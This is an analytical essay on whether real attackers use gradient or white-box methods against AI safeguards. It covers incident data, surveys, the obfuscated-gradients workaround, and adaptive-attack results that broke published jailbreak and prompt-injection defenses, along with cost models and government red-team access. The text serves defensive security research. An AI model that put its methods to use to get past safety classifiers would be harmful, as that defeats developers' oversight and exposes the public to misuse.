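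The idea came from a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. They found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that gradient-based attacks produce.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* also uses data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to recognise phishing pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which went to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest more closely, and the project page has screenshots of 100 evasive pages, which use tricks that had been known for decades.

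This is direct evidence of what some attackers do, but the sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. Pages classified as harmless with high confidence would not have reached the experts, and the most successful attacks may have been among them. A finished page also doesn't always show how its maker arrived at it.

In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past detectors they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the query counts leave out much of the human effort.

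The team also described how Facebook detects spam. Facebook checks an event with several layers, each a mix of machine learning and other techniques, before reaching a verdict. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Because the verdict is delayed and draws on several layers, a spammer may not know which layer caused it, or even that a model was involved.

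Researchers have mostly studied simpler settings. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defenses for it. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, and just three gave a cost in dollars.

All of this evidence predates most work on jailbreaks, and none of it concerns chatbots. Spammers and phishers also need to make money across many attempts, so they favour cheap methods. Someone who wants help with a single serious crime may be willing to spend far more on one success.

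Later papers in other fields have cited the finding, but these citations aren't new evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues when it states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid detection. The paper's own explanation is that outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients, and its operators don't design it for outsiders to query.

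### What practitioners let outsiders see

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI about how much of their systems a third party could reach. They recruited respondents between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online communities. About half of the respondents had models in production, and 201 answered every question.

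Only 4.1% of respondents, or about 11 people, reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and send it inputs, which a direct white-box attack requires. A larger share, 34.6%, reported that outsiders could send the model inputs, whether or not they could also obtain it. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is "often too generous with the attacker", although every type of attack they considered was possible for at least one respondent.

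They also compared the number of queries that respondents allowed with the number that published attacks needed. The right-hand column covers black-box attacks that aim to make a classifier give a wrong answer:

| Queries | Respondents who allowed this many | Published attacks that needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
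| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The remaining 19.1% gave no answer. Most of the published attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few respondents set a limit in that range. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher or absent, so about 24% of respondents would have allowed it. The query limit was therefore an obstacle to the laboratory attacks in this table in most cases, but not all.

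The survey doesn't distinguish between grey-box and black-box access as jailbreak research defines them. Grosse and colleagues counted any visible output, whether a confidence score or only the top answer, and left the distinction to future work. Some of the 34.6% may have exposed scores and others only decisions.

We can also learn little about chatbots from this sample, because the researchers did not invite people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and many respondents came from fields such as healthcare, cybersecurity and the car industry. The low figure for white-box access probably applies to closed chatbots too, because their developers keep the weights private. The query limits may not apply, because a public chatbot has to accept questions from anyone, while a hospital's image classifier may have no outside users.

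### Attacks that leave no record

An attack that nobody detects or reports will not appear in a database or a case study. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this. They end their slides by asking again whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

How much the silence means depends on how likely a gradient attack would be to leave recognisable evidence. Suppose a database holds 200 incidents in which someone evaded an AI system, and that investigators can identify the use of gradients in one case out of ten:

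| Share of incidents that used gradients | Expected number identified | Chance that the database shows none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 5% | 1 | 37% |
| 20% | 4 | 2% |
| 50% | 10 | less than 0.01% |

Under these invented assumptions, finding no gradient-based attacks would be good evidence that they are not common, but very little evidence against occasional use. If investigators could identify only one in 100 such attacks, they would have a 37% chance of finding none even if half of all cases involved gradients.

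Investigators would probably struggle to identify a private gradient search from the finished prompt alone. A search on a live service is easier to notice because it involves a long series of similar queries. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence against searches on live services than against transfer attacks.

Public reports also tend to describe the damage without describing the search for a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues cite cases in which lone attackers, a terrorist group and state hackers used AI models as evidence that misuse happens. They don't say whether these users had to get past any safeguards or, if so, how they did it.

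The most prominent jailbreak case of 2026 involved Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic released the model on June 9, and that on June 12 the US government banned non-US citizens from using it because of a jailbreak that affected cybersecurity. Anthropic could not filter users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. According to F5, a security company, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and non-universal, and added a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of tests. Here too, neither account explains how anyone found the jailbreak, so the case doesn't show whether gradients were used.

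FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 about two weeks after its return, with the new classifier in place. The result does not conflict with the June case, because a model can have narrow jailbreaks even when a test finds no universal one.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks modelled on the one used for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it applies and how easy it is to deploy. If companies adopt the scale, cases would be easier to compare, but investigators would also have to record how each jailbreak was developed to learn whether attackers use gradients.

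The argument from cost doesn't depend on incident reports. Apruzzese and colleagues reason that an attacker will choose the cheapest method that works. An attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit could expect to spend $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 without using gradients, so a more elaborate search would waste effort. The argument is weaker for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because the cheap attacks failed on them. A determined attacker might pay for a more elaborate search or switch to a model that is easier to break.

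Attackers who don't compute gradients may still run a similar search. Nasr and colleagues considered the objection that attackers wouldn't compute gradients to carry out their attack on Magika, Gmail's file classifier. They suggest that an attacker could use random search instead, which anyone could run in private because Magika is publicly available.

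## Whether defenders should still test with full access

A company that keeps its weights secret can still run gradient attacks on its own safeguard, but researchers disagree about what the company would learn. Many who study attacks hold that a defense should be judged by how well it withstands the best-informed attacker. Critics answer that outsiders can't repeat such an attack, and that companies could reduce the risk more cheaply by changing the system around the model.

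### Searching for the worst case

Random tests can easily miss a rare failure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. But an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and may need only one that works.

A worst-case test looks for the lowest loss that any permitted input can reach:

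L* = min L(x), over every input x that the attacker may send

There are far too many inputs to check them all, so a test can only search for ones with low loss. If the search reaches a loss of 0.5, the lowest achievable loss, L*, is at most 0.5. If it gets stuck at 4, a better search might still go lower, so a failed attack proves less than a successful one.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that an attacker who has gradients can always ignore them, so a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Carlini and colleagues conclude that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. Surviving one particular white-box attack doesn't establish that robustness. In one test, for example, the gradient-based attack GCG failed against Llama-3-8B, but a search without gradients usually worked.

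Carlini and colleagues say researchers should judge a defense under the conditions it claims to withstand. By that rule, if a company claims only to stop outsiders, a white-box attack does not refute that claim. But they don't think a defender can reasonably assume that its method will stay secret.

### Defenses that only hide their gradients

A gradient attack can fail because the gradient is useless, even when an input that defeats the defense exists. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes several causes. The defense may include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, or it may change the input at random. Very long computations can also make gradients vanish or explode.

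Suppose a defense rounds a number x to the nearest whole number u and passes u to the classifier, and the attacker's loss is (u − 3)². At x = 5.2, u is 5 and the loss is 4. A small change to x leaves u at 5, so the slope is zero and the search stops. The attacker can get around this by rounding when computing the loss but ignoring the rounding when computing the slope. The slope of (u − 3)² at u = 5 is 4, so the attacker lowers x. At x = 4.4, u is 4 and the loss falls to 1.

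The same method works on any preprocessing step g that changes its input only slightly. The attacker uses the approximation

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

Against a defense that uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses for image classifiers from a leading 2018 conference, whose developers all claimed they could withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly, and reduced four to 0% accuracy on the attacked images. The other two defenses, which trained the classifier on attacked images, kept accuracies of 47% and 15%.

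One warning sign of obfuscated gradients is that black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A defender can only notice this by running both.

Withholding weights is a different kind of protection, because anyone who obtains the model can still compute its gradients. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of attacks on machine learning, classes both denying access to a classifier and adding noise to its output as security by obscurity. It notes that attackers have used surrogate models to bypass defenses that hide gradients. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) adds that a black-box model may later become white-box.

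### Kerckhoffs's principle

The usual argument for assuming a well-informed attacker comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key stays secret. Claude Shannon later restated this as "the enemy knows the system".

Under the principle, defenders can keep secrets, but those secrets should be small and easy to change. A computer can generate a new 128-bit key almost instantly, while replacing a whole cipher on thousands of machines would be much harder. An attacker trying to guess the key would face about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities.

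Carlini and colleagues require that a secret in a machine-learning defense be easy for the defender to replace and impossible for an attacker to extract by querying the system. A defense that adds the same secret numbers to every output would fail the second condition, because an attacker could recover them by subtracting the expected output.

A safeguard's weights meet these conditions only in part. A company could retrain a small activation probe with little compute, but new weights protect less than a new random key, which has nothing in common with the old one, because classifiers trained on similar data often make the same mistakes. Nasr and colleagues, for example, used retrained copies of Gmail's file classifier as effective surrogates for the original. Outsiders can also learn about a classifier from its decisions without recovering its exact weights.

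Some machine-learning defenses have something closer to a key. Gmail's classifier now uses a secret key to scramble files. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) proposes a detector that checks whether a network's activations break a secret rule, which the defender can change after an attack. Its experiments used a separately trained network for each rule. Training these networks is easy when they are small and only recognize handwritten digits, but it would be expensive with a large language model.

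Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but object to making secrecy the main protection. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore gives a company a reason to find out what would happen if attackers knew how its classifier works, but doesn't oblige the company to publish it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) cites the principle when recommending tests by attackers who know the defense.

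### *The Attacker Moves Second*

The most cited recent evidence for such tests comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The researchers attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers for most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but their tests had used fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose searches with small compute budgets. The researchers used adaptive attacks, which they chose and tuned for each defense.

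They used four kinds of attack: gradient search, a language model trained by trial and error to write attacks, a genetic search in which a language model proposed the changes, and a contest with more than 500 people. The table shows the results of the automated attacks.

| Kind of defense | Defense | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
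| Added instructions | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | all cases tested |
| Training on attacks | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | all cases tested |
| Secret check | MELON | 76% to 95% |

The rates are not comparable between defenses, because the researchers mostly followed each defense's original test. The gap between each defense's old and new results is more informative. For Meta-SecAlign, the originally reported attack success rate was 2% on a fixed set of attacks, compared with 96% here.

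MELON is one of the few defenses for which the effect of secrecy has been measured. It runs a model twice, the second time with a hidden, harmless task, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. Secrecy helped somewhat, but the attack search still succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the defense, compared with 95% with the full details.

The study is much better evidence for adaptive attacks than for gradients. The only gradient result it reports in detail is a 96% success rate against RPO, where the trained attacker reached 98%. The researchers call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Their search attack on the filters received the detector's confidence score, which makes it a grey-box attack. Most of the 12 defenses were built to stop prompt injection rather than jailbreaks.

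People did at least as well as the programs. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the contest participants collectively succeeded in all of them. However, this compares one search with the combined results of hundreds of people.

The researchers put no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. A company that relies on slowing attackers down needs to know both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that attackers can still get past safeguards, but developers have greatly increased the effort this takes. A success rate measured with unlimited effort would not show that improvement.

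### Automated research as a minimum test

Adaptive attacks take skilled work, and a defense's own developers may not try very hard to break it. Panfilov and colleagues propose using AI agents for this work, like those that designed attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard. They argue that any new defense should face at least this test, and that claims of robustness are not credible if the defense fails it.

The proposal would give defenders less excuse for weak testing, because an agent can adapt an attack without waiting for an expert. But passing the test would prove less, since a defense might survive only because the agent was not good enough. Panfilov and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, AutoAdvExBench, in which the best agents succeeded against only 21% of real defenses for image classifiers, compared with 75% of simplified ones made for practice. Newer agents would probably do better, but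 they could still miss weaknesses.

Panfilov and colleagues expect little serious misuse, partly because their own methods need the target's gradients. A developer can supply those gradients when testing its own safeguard. If the safeguard then fails, the developer learns of a weakness in the classifier, but not how likely an outsider is to find it.

### The case for changing the system instead

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that most companies should not pay for robust models. Robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as standard training, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

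Their cost model compares an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by z. A share p of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ, and a successful attack costs cₐ. The ordinary model falls for every attack, while the robust one errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. Leaving out training costs, the two are equally good when

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp](1 − A + z)

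If the two kinds of error are equally bad, this reduces to z = Ap. If the non-robust model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%.

The result changes if attacks cost more than ordinary errors. Solving the same equation for z gives

z = cₐpA / [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp]

Suppose that only one input in 10,000 is an attack:

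| Cost of a successful attack, relative to an ordinary error | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 percentage points |
| 100 | 0.9 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 8.6 percentage points |

Raff and colleagues recognise that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, for example if a jailbreak helped someone build a weapon. Their case against preparing for white-box attacks depends more on p, which they put at about zero. They argue that anyone with that much access probably has an easier way to do harm. They consider grey-box and black-box attempts to fool a classifier realistic.

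They recommend cheaper measures to make attacks rarer. A company can ask for a credit card at sign-up, add hand-written rules, retrain its model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and have experts check a random sample of decisions. They reviewed eight reported attacks and found that such measures suited most of them. In one attack, fraudsters used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass facial recognition at a Chinese tax office and took $77 million. In-person registration would have been a better remedy than a more robust face recogniser.

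The antivirus product Cylance was hard to protect without robust methods because customers run it on their own computers. Attackers could take it apart and learn which pieces of text made a file look harmless. A company that deploys a published safety model has much the same problem, because attackers can examine the model too.

Later work supports parts of this argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues that most defenses against gradient attacks are not worthwhile in network intrusion detection, partly because real traffic limits what an attacker can change. This may not apply to public chatbots, which anyone can query. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns against ranking weaknesses by attack success rate alone. A less reliable attack on an assistant that can read private email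 may do more damage than a reliable jailbreak of an isolated chatbot.

*SecPO* (2026) reports that training a model on simulated prompt injections protected it against stronger attacks it had not seen, which challenges the assumption that such protection makes a model less useful. If that holds up, z could be close to zero for some defenses. However, many of the defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* had also done well in their developers' own tests, and *SecPO* still recommends several layers of protection.

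Raff and colleagues' equation also concerns whether to build a robust model, not whether to test the existing one. A white-box test takes far fewer resources than robust training, and its result may lead to an easy fix, such as a stricter limit on accounts.

### Testing with more access than attackers have

Companies have given outside testers more access than an attacker would get. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave US and British government testers its classifier scores, versions of its models without safeguards, and design details. The company found that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries. One universal jailbreak prompted Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching that attack.

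OpenAI gave the British testers similar access. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, some about configuration errors that let harmful content avoid moderation altogether. The UK's AI Security Institute also says its evaluations benefited from non-public tools and safeguard details.

This access depends on the companies' consent. In September 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that the institute had not received Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Testers who start after a release can still find flaws, but the company can no longer fix them before launch.

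### One safeguard, two test results

In a hypothetical example, a developer puts a private classifier in front of a closed model. The developer's researchers use the classifier's weights to search in private for prompts that get past it, then send those prompts to the full system. They get harmful answers to 80 of 100 requests. In a second test, 20 experienced people use ordinary accounts. The developer bans each of them after 50 blocked attempts, and none of the 1,000 attempts succeeds.

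Like FAR.AI's 1,000 random combinations, the second result doesn't rule out a true success rate of 0.3% per attempt. At that rate, if the attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 14% chance of succeeding before losing one account and a 78% chance before losing ten.

| Claim about the safeguard | White-box test (80% success) | Outsider test (no successes) |
|---|---|---|
| Some prompts defeat it | proved | not ruled out |
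| It would hold if the classifier leaked | refuted | not tested |
| Outsiders succeed 80% of the time | not supported | contradicted for these testers |
| A similar outsider with one account will probably fail | not tested | supported |
| No outsider can break it | not supported | not supported |

To estimate how much work a persistent outsider would need, the developer could use the method proposed in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). Testers continue after they would have been banned, and the developer records each ban. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to the testers' total.

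Suppose the testers need 40 hours and 600 blocked attempts to find a jailbreak. If each account allows 50 blocked attempts, they need 12 accounts. If each account takes five hours to obtain, the total is 100 hours. If identity checks are weak and an account takes ten minutes, the total is 42 hours. Clymer and colleagues would then compare this effort with the time that would-be attackers are willing to spend, and estimate how much harm the safeguard prevents.

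The white-box result enters the estimate through the chance of a leak. Let q be the chance that an attacker obtains the classifier or an equally useful copy, and suppose that an outsider without it has a 1% chance of getting an answer to a given request. The overall chance is

(1 − q) × 1% + q × 80%

If q is 0.1%, the total is about 1.1%, and the white-box weakness hardly matters. If q is 2%, the total is about 2.6%, and leaks account for most of it. The developer could then reduce the risk by guarding the classifier more closely or making it more robust. This calculation assumes that the protected model itself stays private, because someone who stole that model too would hardly need a jailbreak.
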